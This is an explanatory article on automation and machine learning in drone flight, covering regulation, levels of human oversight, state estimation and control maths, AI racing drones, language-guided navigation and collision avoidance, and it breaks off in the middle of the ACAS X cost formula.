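# AI in Drone Flight: Automation, Pilot Training, Certification and Human Oversight

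## Drones, their pilots and the degrees of automation

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with the control station and radio link that connect it to people on the ground. Official texts call this an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). The remote pilot flies or commands it, and the operator is the organisation or person legally responsible for the flight. On a small job, one person may be both. Software, some of which uses machine learning, now does much of the steering that remote pilots once did by hand, so they spend more of each flight supervising.

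In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces civil aviation rules and certifies aircraft and pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's common aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft designs, while national authorities handle most dealings with individual drone operators.

Civil operators mostly fly drones with cameras to photograph property, check power lines and phone masts, and map building sites. Others deliver packages or spray crops. By 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). Police forces and fire services fly drones too. In the FAA's survey of drone operators for the 2026 compendium to its aerospace forecast, 95 percent of respondents from emergency-response organisations reported several kinds of work, most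 commonly search and rescue, training, tactical support and disaster response. Armed forces use drones to conduct surveillance, find targets, carry supplies and attack.

The size of the American drone fleet depends on which drones are counted. At the end of 2025, the FAA counted 424,516 drones with an active registration under Part 107, the rule for non-recreational drones below 55 pounds, and 8,637 heavier active drones. Recreational drones are harder to count because one registration covers all the drones a hobbyist owns. The FAA's best estimate is about 1.6 million, within a range of 0.41 to 1.93 million. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a figure of more than one million commercial drones, which comes from an earlier FAA forecast. That figure is close to the total of 1,074,451 Part 107 registrations since 2016, including lapsed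 ones. The FAA has since moved its main forecast to active drones.

The FAA's *Active Pilots Summary* (2026) lists 493,396 certificated remote pilots at the end of 2025 and 523,262 on 1 June 2026. The 2025 figure was some 60,000 higher than the FAA had projected a year earlier. About 78 percent of the 2025 total held no other pilot certificate, so they qualified through a knowledge test and are not licensed to fly crewed aircraft. Not all remote pilots fly for a living. Among the Part 107 registrants who answered the FAA's survey, 26.7 percent had flown only for recreation that year and 7.8 percent had not flown at all.

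### The parts of a drone system

Most small drones are multicopters, which fly on four or more rotors. *Basic Concepts*, from the open-source autopilot project PX4, explains that they can hover precisely and take off vertically, but their flights are generally shorter and slower than those of other types. A fixed-wing drone covers far more ground on the same battery but cannot hover.

The autopilot is flight software that runs on a small onboard computer, the flight controller. It uses readings from motion sensors, a barometer and a satellite-navigation receiver to calculate how fast each motor should turn. Some drones carry a second, more powerful computer, which PX4's developers call the companion computer. It handles heavier work such as computer vision, the analysis of camera images.

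The control station on the ground may be a handheld controller with two sticks, a tablet, a laptop or a room full of screens. A radio link carries commands to the aircraft and sends back telemetry such as position, battery charge and warnings. PX4 does not need sticks in its automatic modes, so a remote pilot can run a whole flight from a laptop. The system also includes anything else the operator uses to control and launch the aircraft. EASA's *Types of drone the Regulation refers to* includes the catapult that some drones need.

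Even when a pilot flies a drone by hand, the commands go through the autopilot, because nobody could set the speeds of four rotors separately many times a second. When the remote pilot of a typical camera drone pushes a stick forward, the stick position sets a target forward speed, and the autopilot adjusts the motor speeds to reach it.

### One flight over a roof

Suppose a surveyor, who is also the remote pilot, needs photographs of a slate roof after a storm. The average working flight in the FAA's survey lasted 24 minutes at about 224 feet, but a roof would usually be photographed from lower. The surveyor checks the weather, the airspace restrictions and whether anyone will be underneath, then draws a box around the house on a tablet map. Planning software fills the box with parallel passes, spaced so that the photographs overlap, and turns them into waypoints, which are positions for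 the drone to reach in order. The surveyor compares the planned height with the trees and the television aerial, and sets a greater height for the trip home.

Before takeoff, the surveyor inspects the propellers and battery while the autopilot runs its own checks. Software can block the flight, and PX4, for example, will not arm the motors unless the aircraft is in what its developers call a "healthy" state.

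The surveyor then presses one button. The autopilot lifts the drone, flies it to the first waypoint, follows each pass and triggers the camera. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the autopilot tilts it back before the surveyor could react. During this stretch the surveyor doesn't steer, but has to keep watching the drone, the street and the sky. If an air ambulance comes over the hill, the surveyor will probably hear it first and must bring the drone down, since many small drones can't detect a helicopter.

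A strip of lead near the chimney looks loose, so the surveyor switches to a manual mode and steers the drone in for a closer picture. The autopilot still holds height and position whenever the sticks are centred. On some drones, a camera-based obstacle detector also stops the aircraft before it reaches the brickwork. If the battery runs down to a preset level or the radio link fails, the autopilot takes the drone up to the height chosen earlier, flies it back and lands it on a spot that the surveyor keeps clear.

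The surveyor steers for a small part of the flight but makes nearly every decision about whether to start, continue or stop it.

### Written rules and learned components

Most of what the autopilot did over the roof is conventional automation, which follows rules an engineer wrote. To hold altitude, for example, the software subtracts the measured height from the target and changes the thrust in proportion to the difference. It also adjusts for how fast the difference is changing and how long it has lasted. If the drone is at 29.5 metres and the target is 30, the software increases thrust slightly. Following waypoints is simpler still. The drone flies toward the next position on a list and, once within a set distance of it, moves on to the one after. If either function goes wrong, an engineer can examine the rule to find out why.

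Nobody can write a comparable formula for recognising a chimney, or a thin wire against a grey sky, from the pixels of a camera image. Developers instead give a program many example images labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are good enough. If the program then misses a wire, developers cannot trace the error to a single line of code. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training, on data or in a simulator. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats such systems as a new challenge for aviation because their abilities come from learning.

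The word "learned" is in the past tense for a reason. In slides on the roadmap, the FAA (2024) separated learned AI, which is fixed once training ends and gives the same output for the same input, from learning AI, which can go on changing during operation. An obstacle detector of the first kind will behave on its thousandth flight as it did in testing, provided it receives the same images. (It won't receive the same images, which is where much of the difficulty lies.)

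The amount of machine learning in a drone doesn't determine how much human involvement it needs. A drone that loses its control link can return home without human help or machine learning. A learned detector can draw a box around a missing hiker on the remote pilot's screen, but it doesn't steer the drone.

### Within and beyond visual line of sight

The surveyor could see the drone directly, rather than through its camera, throughout the flight. Regulators call this flight within visual line of sight (VLOS). In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the remote pilot cannot see the drone directly because it is too far away or something blocks the view. A small multicopter shrinks to a dot within several hundred metres, so the line-of-sight limit rules out much useful work. Badgi (2026) writes in *Beyond Line of Sight* that routine BVLOS flight could transform emergency response, infrastructure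 inspection and logistics.

Eyesight matters this much because the rules of the air depend on it. The *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, attributes the freedom of visual flight to the pilot's own perception, because a trained pilot who can see the surroundings can keep clear of other aircraft, terrain and obstacles without instructions. Existing flight rules are written for a pilot on board. A remote pilot on the ground can still do a reduced version of the job when the drone and, for example, an approaching helicopter are both in view.

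When a pilot can't see the drone directly, other sources must provide the information the pilot's eyes would have supplied. A surveyor whose tablet freezes can look up to find the drone, but a remote pilot thirty kilometres away relies entirely on satellite navigation and telemetry for its position. The onboard camera gives only a narrow, delayed view. Trees and wires must appear on a stored map or be detected by the drone's sensors. A combination of sensors and software known as detect and avoid finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. The radio link may also fail when no one is near enough to help, so the software needs a safe response prepared in advance. A person may still approve the route and watch the screens, but the drone's systems now handle moment-to-moment perception.

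According to GAO, US operators who want to fly BVLOS must therefore obtain a waiver or exemption and show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these case-by-case approvals with a general rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review. In the longer run, the FAA also wants crewed aviation to move from "looking out of plexiglass windows" toward electronic awareness among all aircraft.

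### From hand flying to flight with nobody watching

Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to a control loop, the repeating cycle in which a command goes out, a measurement comes back and the next command corrects the error. A person **in the loop** gives the commands and judges the results. A person **on the loop** lets the machine do both, but monitors it and can step in. When the person is **off the loop**, the machine runs unmonitored. In debates about weapons, the same phrases usually refer to the decision to attack, so a military drone can fly itself to an area and still have a person in the loop for the strike.

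*JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer scale, with six levels. EU Drone Port's summary of that work, *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, illustrates the levels using the example of controlling a drone's airspeed.

| Level | Who does the work | Airspeed as an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | The person, unaided | The pilot works the throttle with no airspeed reading |
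| 1. Assisted | The person, with information from the machine | A display gives the airspeed and its limits; the pilot adjusts the throttle |
| 2. Task reduction | The person leads and the machine does part of the task | The pilot chooses an airspeed; the machine works the throttle |
| 3. Supervised | The machine, while the person watches continuously | The machine chooses the airspeed under the pilot's eye |
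| 4. Manage by exception | The machine, which alerts the person to problems | The machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it crosses a limit |
| 5. Full automation | The machine; the person normally cannot step in during flight | Nobody expects the pilot to monitor or correct the airspeed |

Above level 0, each level applies only inside an operational design domain, the stated conditions (weather, light, terrain and so on) in which the function is meant to work. The largest practical change comes between level 3, where someone must watch all the time, and level 4, where someone need only be available. That level 4 role fits neither "in" nor "on" the loop very well. EU Drone Port's example of level 4 is the "drone-in-a-box", a surveillance drone that flies from its own docking station. Once nobody has to watch each aircraft continuously, one person can more plausibly take charge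 of several, which is called one-to-many operation.

The levels apply to individual functions, and a single flight can combine several levels. During the roof flight, the autopilot flew the passes at roughly level 3, while spotting helicopters stayed at level 0. A drone following a cyclist has to sense the person, control its flight and react to obstacles, and each of these functions may be at a different level. For this reason, JARUS warns that describing a whole system in terms of levels can oversimplify it. JARUS also doubts that every safety-related function will ever become fully autonomous, and gives responsibility for the safety of the operation as an example of one that may not.

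The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also starts from tasks, and classifies automation by whether it can perform the task, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot can perform the task instead. *Assistive* automation only helps the pilot. *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it. *Alternative* automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot can perform the task and may have to when conditions fall outside the automation's limits. With *autonomous* automation, the pilot cannot perform the task, so the software must handle every condition that could arise in the operation.

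That is a strict use of "autonomous", and others use the word differently. In PX4, an autonomous mode is any mode that needs no stick input, including a plain return to the takeoff point. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) defines an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot's intervention and uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone, by comparison, follows a route fixed before takeoff and depends on its remote pilot when something unplanned happens. EASA allows automatic drones in all its categories of operation but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. The roof survey is autonomous by PX4's definition but automatic by EASA's, so it can take place in the open category if it meets the other conditions.

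## How a drone flies itself and where machine learning enters

An autopilot flies a drone by repeating a short cycle many times a second. It reads the sensors, estimates the drone's position and motion, picks the next point to aim for, works out the commands to get there and sends them to the motors. On the roof flight, written rules governed every step. Learned components can now handle any of these steps, and in some research drones a neural network performs most of them.

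The parts of the cycle run at different speeds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology. Each second, its gyroscopes measured rotation 2,000 times, its accelerometers measured acceleration 1,000 times, its camera took 90 pictures, and its controller issued 500 sets of motor commands. The autopilot has to combine readings that arrive at different times and have different kinds of error.

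### Estimating position and motion

Engineers call the drone's position, velocity and orientation its state. No single sensor measures all of it well. A barometer's height reading drifts as the weather changes, and a satellite fix can be off by a metre or more. An accelerometer responds quickly, but its small constant errors build up when its readings are used to calculate velocity and position.

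The usual tool for combining them is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. To predict, it takes the last estimate and moves it forward using the motion sensors. It also keeps a figure for how uncertain the estimate is, which grows with every prediction. When an independent measurement arrives, from the barometer for instance, the filter moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

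new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the Kalman gain. For a single quantity such as height, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 29.8 metres, the barometer reads 30.2, P is 0.1 and R is 0.3. Then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 29.9 metres. A more precise barometer would have a smaller R, and the estimate would move further toward its reading.

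A real filter does this for many quantities at once. The one on the Delft drone tracks sixteen numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and six for the constant errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. It estimates these errors during the flight and subtracts them from the sensor readings.

### From a target to motor speeds

Planning turns the mission into a target for the present moment. On a survey this can be as simple as a point a little further along the line to the next waypoint. Control then has to close the gap between the target and the estimate, and most autopilots do this with some version of the PID law (proportional, integral, derivative), which the roof drone used to hold its height:

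u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here u is the correction to the thrust and e is the error, the target height minus the estimated height. The term ∫e dt is the error added up over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers that set how strongly each term counts. Engineers choose them by calculation and test flights.

For example, a drone might need 50 percent thrust to hover and have gains of 8, 1 and 5. Its target is 30 metres and it is at 29.5, so e is 0.5. The error has added up to 1.0 metre-seconds, and the drone is climbing at 0.2 metres per second, so de/dt is −0.2. The correction is 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 4, and thrust goes to 54 percent. About a second later, the drone is at 29.9 metres and climbing at 0.5 metres per second, and the accumulated error is 1.3. The correction is now 0.8 + 1.3 − 2.5 = −0.4. The autopilot cuts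 thrust to 49.6 percent while the drone is still below its target, which keeps it from shooting past.

The integral term corrects for an error in the hover setting itself. If the battery weakens and the drone needs 52 percent to hover rather than 50, the proportional term alone would leave it a quarter of a metre too low, because it needs an error of that size to produce the missing 2 percent. The integral term keeps growing until it supplies the 2 percent instead.

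Moving sideways requires a chain of such controllers. An error in position sets a desired velocity, an error in velocity sets a tilt, and an error in tilt sets a rate of rotation. The last controller speeds up the rotors on one side and slows those on the other.

### When satellite positioning fails

Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, which barely reach indoors, and a cheap jammer can drown them out. Without these signals, a drone can still estimate its position from its motion sensors, but not accurately for long. It adds up accelerations to get velocity and velocities to get position, so any constant error accumulates too. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the position estimate is off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

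A camera can slow that growth. In visual-inertial odometry, software picks distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a window, and follows them from frame to frame. Their shifts show how the camera has turned and in which direction it has moved. One camera can't show how far it has moved, because a short move past a near object looks the same as a long move past a distant one, so the software uses accelerometer readings to work out the distance. The combined estimate still drifts slowly, but a drone can remove the drift if its software recognises something whose position is on a map.

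*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing system built at the University of Zurich and Intel. A neural network found the corners of the race gates in the camera image. Geometry and a map of the track turned those corners into a position, and a Kalman filter merged it with the odometry. The Delft drone used no odometry and corrected its inertial estimate from the gates alone. On its fastest successful flight, 963 of 1,620 camera frames showed enough corners for a fix, and the filter had to predict the drone's position in the rest. The Delft filter needs a list of every gate's position, which a drone in an unmapped tunnel would not have, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the system had no preloaded map of the course.

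### What learned components can take over

Recognition is the most established use of machine learning in drone flight. The Delft team's network, GateNet, marks each pixel of an image as gate or not gate. The team trained it on seven synthetic images for every real one, making the synthetic ones by pasting warped pictures of gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls and then adding blur, noise and odd lighting. Conventional software processes the network's output. A line detector finds the edges of the marked area, and the points where those lines cross are taken as the corners. Further tests discard any corner too far from the position the filter predicts, so the software can catch some of the network's mistakes.

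For avoiding obstacles, a network can estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and an ordinary planner can then choose a clear path. Or the network can propose the path itself. (Other aircraft, which are small in the image and approach fast, are a separate and harder problem.)

Learned components can also steer the drone. Swift's control network took the estimated state and output a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human racing pilot gives with the sticks. The Delft network commands the four motors directly, with no PID controller in between. The team removed this conventional inner controller because its behaviour becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits, as they are for much of a race. The network is tiny by current standards, with 24 inputs, three layers of 64 units, four outputs and about 10,000 adjustable numbers in total,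 and it runs on the flight controller's own processor.

Learned controllers are harder to maintain than PID controllers. When a drone overshoots, an engineer can raise Kd in a PID controller, but with a learned controller the engineer has to change the training, run it again, and then check that nothing else got worse.

Both of these steering networks work from the filter's estimate, not from camera images. Bahnam and colleagues consider this a weakness because their network treats the estimate as exact, which it never is. They suggest training perception and control together.

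### Learning to fly in simulation

Nobody could write down the right motor command for each instant of a race, so there are no labelled examples to learn from. Both teams therefore used reinforcement learning. The network, called a policy, flies a simulated drone, so early crashes do no damage. A formula scores each step of the flight, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

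The score, or reward, has to cover everything the designers want. In the Delft simulator, which advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, the drone earns reward for each metre it gains on the next gate and a bonus for passing through. It loses reward for spinning fast, for crossing a gate off centre and for pointing the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate. In most versions, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for ten metres of progress. Hitting a gate also ends the flight, so the drone can earn no further reward. One early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum so sharply that they overheated, and the team had to add a penalty for abrupt changes.

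A policy that flies well in simulation may still crash a real drone because the simulated motors, air and cameras all differ slightly from the real ones. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone around the track under a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to measure position very accurately, and recorded how the drone's sensor readings and movements differed from the simulation. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. This works well but requires access to the track and expensive equipment.

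The Delft team had no motion capture at the competition and relied mainly on domain randomisation. Every simulated flight used new values for the drone's thrust, drag, motor response and other properties, mostly within 50 percent of the measured figures in the most cautious version. A policy that can fly all of these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one. The real drone kept flying on its fastest lap even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 percent.

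The team's simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates matched less closely, because the simulator left out the errors in visual position estimates that caused some of the real crashes. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to establish a drone's safety mainly in simulation.

### Racing against human champions

Racing is an unusually clean test of flying skill because people and software fly the same course in similar aircraft. Autonomous racing drones have improved quickly. In the first autonomous competition, in 2016, the best of 11 teams got through 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). In 2019, a professional pilot flew the AlphaPilot challenge course in six seconds, and the two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long.

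Autonomous drones caught up with human champions in 2022, when Swift raced three of them after each had had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest race time by half a second. Swift had the advantage of responding in about 40 milliseconds, against 220 for an expert pilot, and its inertial sensors measured accelerations that a person on the ground cannot feel. The humans had faster cameras, at 120 frames a second against 30. Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and only two from being slower.

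The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi took place in a much less controlled setting. According to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), the rules allowed one forward-facing camera and one inertial unit. The organisers supplied the drones, and the hall had no motion capture. TU Delft's newspaper, Delta, reported in *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* that the university's drone beat 13 other AI teams. The drone then won a knockout tournament against human champions. Its top speed on the track was just over 100 kilometres an hour.

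The official times need some care. The Delft drone flew its two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but the results give no time for either of the humans it faced, and none for either side in the final. Human pilots who did post times in other heats took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds. So the drone was clearly faster than anything a person managed in that tournament, though Live Science goes too far in reporting that it posted faster times than three champions who, in their heats against it, posted none. (That article dates from October 2026, when *Science Robotics* published the study. The race is the one from April 2025.)

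In the next season's final, in January 2026, human pilot MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. The deciding heat ended when the drone hit a gate and could not recover. The organiser's press release, carried as City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), reports that the same drone flew the event's fastest autonomous lap, in 12.032 seconds. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published by the losing team's institute, quotes one of its researchers on the difference between Kim and the drone: "He fell, and he was able to recover." Swift had the same limitation as the drone, since nobody had trained it to continue after a crash.

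These results show that software can fly a known course as fast as the best human pilots, or faster. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would finish an ordinary job. A racing team can accept a crash for a faster lap, and the Delft team had several controllers that balanced speed and reliability differently. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4 percent of 43 flights. Development and hardware problems caused most of the failures, but an inspection company with the same record would fail on about one flight in nine.

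Racing alongside other drones adds to the difficulty. In the four-drone race in 2025, the Delft drone, which could not detect other drones, flew into one. Dajani describes a four-drone race in 2026 in which two drones clipped gates almost at once, another spiralled off course and one finished. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones trained to race against opponents, but a motion-capture system supplies every competitor's position, so the work is more relevant to tactics than to perception.

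Drones also fly more slowly when the course is uncertain. At the California semi-final of the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest founded by the defence company Anduril, teams did not know exactly where the gates would stand. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed. A Czech team had its drone look for one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next. The team came ninth of fifteen and reached the final.

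### Flying on instructions in words

A racing policy has a single task, fixed in training. Since 2025 several groups have tried to let a person state the task in a sentence, such as an order to fly to a white building with a dark flat roof, turn left and go on to a beige one. They use vision-language-action models, which add a movement output to a model trained on images and text. The models take text, so a speech recogniser would first have to transcribe a spoken order, and it can make mistakes.

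*Exp2VLA* (2026) describes the basic loop. The software combines the current camera image, the drone's state and the command into an input for the model, which returns a short batch of actions, each consisting of a forward speed, a vertical speed and a rate of turn. The drone carries out these actions, takes a new image and repeats the process until it is within a set distance of the target or runs out of time.

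A machine learning model can replace the planner while conventional software keeps the aircraft level. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a test drone on which the model produced twelve waypoints at a time, ten times a second. A path tracker turned these into speeds, and the ordinary flight controller handled stability. The model had about one billion parameters, and the whole system ran on board. Four competing navigation models were too large for the drone's computer.

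| Experiment | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Commands seen in training, and new ones | Simulation: 83% and 75%. Real drone: 67% and 50% |
| *WorldVLN*, 2026 | Short manoeuvres such as approaching an object or moving sideways | 79% with fixed wording, 78% with free wording |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Flying to one or two described landmarks | Simulation: 63% in familiar places, 51% in new ones. Real drone: 53% |
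| *Fly as Instructed*, 2026 | A mixed suite of 521 test flights | 84% reached the goal, 77% stopped correctly |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because each group defined success differently. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, a flight counted as a success if it ended within 25 metres of the goal without a collision. On the real drone, an observer judged whether the flight had followed the instruction and whether the landmark was near the centre or lower centre of the last picture.

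Comparisons within a row are more useful. *GRaD-Nav++* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lost 16 points on familiar tasks and 25 on new ones when it moved from simulation to a real drone. *WorldVLN* (2026) lost only about one point when instructions were phrased freely. On the longer tasks in the *Fly as Instructed* (2026) test suite, the *WorldVLN* model reached the goal in 45 percent of flights and stopped correctly in 32 percent. That paper's own system did far better but still hit something in 13 percent of flights.

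Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of errors, based on 300 real flights at ten sites. Of these flights, 160 succeeded, and most of the other 140 failed because the model picked the wrong landmark or the drone turned too far and left the route. Flights succeeded less often on university campuses (46 percent) than in parks, factories and city streets (56 percent), probably because campus buildings look alike. The drone did no better in places that were in the training data.

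The landmark errors are consistent with a separate test on still images, in which the same model located a described object acceptably in 64 percent of cases. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 managed 63 percent, so a bigger general model would not obviously solve the problem. The excessive turns occur instead because the model plans only a few moments ahead and cannot detect that small heading errors have added up. Liu and colleagues propose checking the landmark before the drone commits to a route. A remote pilot could also check it if the software showed which building it had chosen.

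### How the cycle breaks

A learned component can fail when conditions differ from its training. Swift's perception depended on the track looking as it had before, so a change in lighting could make it fail, while human pilots cope with such changes easily. The Delft gate detector needs rectangular gates. The software may not detect either problem, because a network produces an output for any image. Engineers can add a simple, trusted monitor to check a learned controller, an arrangement called run-time assurance, but the monitor also needs a dependable estimate of the drone's state.

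Sensors can also fail by returning wrong values that look valid. In the Delft drone's hardest turns, thrust and vibration pushed the accelerometers past their limit of 16 times gravity, and they began to return erratic values. The Kalman filter used these values, its position estimate became badly wrong, and the drone crashed. The team then computed the acceleration the motors should produce and used that figure whenever it differed from the sensor's by more than 22 metres per second squared. With the controller that won the time trial, two of four flights succeeded without the correction, and all three succeeded with it. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, since a drone that crashes on one flight in four would still complete three in a row 42 percent of the time.

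The camera's long cables picked up interference from other parts, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the software discarded measurements that disagreed with its prediction. On another flight, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate using only its prediction, and hit the next.

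Delay is a less visible problem. A controller that works from old measurements keeps pushing after the drone has reached its target, then corrects too late in the other direction. With enough delay, the corrections grow into an oscillation. At the Delft drone's top speed of 28 metres per second, an image that arrives 17 milliseconds late was taken about half a metre behind the drone's current position. The team therefore stamped each image with its capture time, corrected the estimate for that moment and then reapplied the newer inertial readings. In simulation, this cut the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10 on a course whose gates were 1.5 metres wide.

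That method works only if engineers can measure the delay in advance. Smith (2025), in *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*, describes a university team that moved its software onto a drone supplied by the organisers. The first tests and manual flights worked, but the delay in the sensor readings varied too much. The drone crashed in an autonomous test flight, and the team ran out of time while trying to improve the calibration.

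## Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

During the roof survey, the surveyor listened for helicopters and was ready to bring the drone down. In BVLOS flight, a detect-and-avoid system has to watch for other aircraft, and the remote pilot may see them only as symbols on a screen.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes three layers of protection against mid-air collisions. Planners keep routes apart before takeoff, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. During the flight, controllers or pilots keep aircraft a comfortable distance apart. Collision avoidance is the last resort and works mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. A drone needs to manage both in-flight layers because it is supposed to give way early. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill,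 Maki et al., 2023) argues that if the aircraft with the right of way has to dodge, the other one has already failed to yield.

### From first detection back to the planned route

Suppose a drone is following a power line at 50 knots when a helicopter approaches from the opposite direction at 100 knots. A sensor first has to detect the helicopter. One reading shows little about where the helicopter is going, so the software combines successive readings into a track, usually with a Kalman filter like the one that estimates the drone's own position. If a camera and a radio receiver both report an aircraft, the software must also determine whether they detected the same one.

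Next, the software assesses the collision risk by projecting both aircraft's paths forward and checking how close they could come. The helicopter may turn or climb in the meantime, so an early alarm is often unnecessary, but waiting too long may leave no time to act.

If the threat is real, the drone climbs, descends or turns. A multicopter can also stop, but studies reviewed by Katz and colleagues found that speed changes help little this late and are more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier. According to GAO, software on some drones flies the manoeuvre, while other systems only supply information and leave the flying to a person.

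Finally, the drone has to return to its course. In a crewed aircraft the pilot does this, but a drone may need software that can rejoin the route without creating a new conflict. Engineers are still developing that software.

The drone and the helicopter are closing at 150 knots, or about 250 feet per second. Detection at three miles leaves roughly a minute for the whole sequence, and detection at 2,000 feet leaves eight seconds.

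### Aircraft that broadcast and aircraft that do not

Aircraft that broadcast their position are the easiest to detect. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and transmits it at least once a second, along with its altitude and velocity. The transmitting equipment is called ADS-B Out and the receiving equipment ADS-B In. A drone operator can put the receiver on the drone or on the ground. One operator told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away, early enough to change course.

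US rules require ADS-B Out around the busiest airports and at higher altitudes, but many of the aircraft that fly as low as drones are not required to have it. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power it. Crop dusters and some helicopters never enter airspace that requires it, and the FAA lets police and military crews switch it off for sensitive missions. Engineers call aircraft that don't broadcast "non-cooperative", though their pilots may be following the rules.

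Drones generally may not transmit on ADS-B because the FAA fears that large numbers of them would saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on. A drone can therefore receive a helicopter's position over ADS-B, but the helicopter pilot does not receive the drone's.

To find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, a drone needs a sensor that can detect the aircraft itself. Manufacturers, operators and researchers interviewed by GAO described the main options.

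| Method | What it can find | Useful features | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Broadcasting aircraft only | Gives position, altitude and velocity from a few miles away | Hills block the signal; false or jammed satellite signals corrupt the data |
| Cameras | Aircraft in view | Can cover all directions, from the drone or a tripod | Clouds and darkness; birds that look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Aircraft within earshot | Can identify the type of aircraft and its general direction | Wind and road noise; best in quiet, remote places |
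| Ground radar | Aircraft that reflect its signal | Works day and night | Can have a short range; hard to move, so it ties the drone to one area |

Groups representing private pilots want drones to carry ADS-B In plus one of the other sensors. A second sensor would also help if the first failed or someone jammed the satellite signals. Drone companies object to the weight. One told GAO that extra equipment could reduce safety because a heavier drone does more damage in a collision.

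By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers. It had accepted each of these methods at least once, but most waivers relied on ADS-B In. Much of the permitted BVLOS flying in the United States has therefore depended on other aircraft broadcasting their positions.

### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

Once the software is tracking another aircraft, it must decide how to avoid a collision. TCAS, the system on today's airliners, uses rules that engineers wrote. It projects both aircraft along straight lines, allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, and recommends the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation. Many other rules cover special cases, and a small change to one can affect collisions and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS can also fail when people don't behave as its designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen,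 Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

For ACAS X, a newer family of systems developed with FAA funding, engineers describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out in advance the best action for every situation.

For vertical manoeuvres, a situation, or state, consists of five things: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the last advice given, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated horizontally. To account for uncertainty, the model of motion gives the other aircraft random accelerations, with small ones more likely than large ones, and the pilot a random delay before responding. Engineers then assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. Without these smaller penalties, the safest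 policy would be to alert constantly, and pilots would stop trusting the alerts.

Written in terms of costs, the calculation is:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

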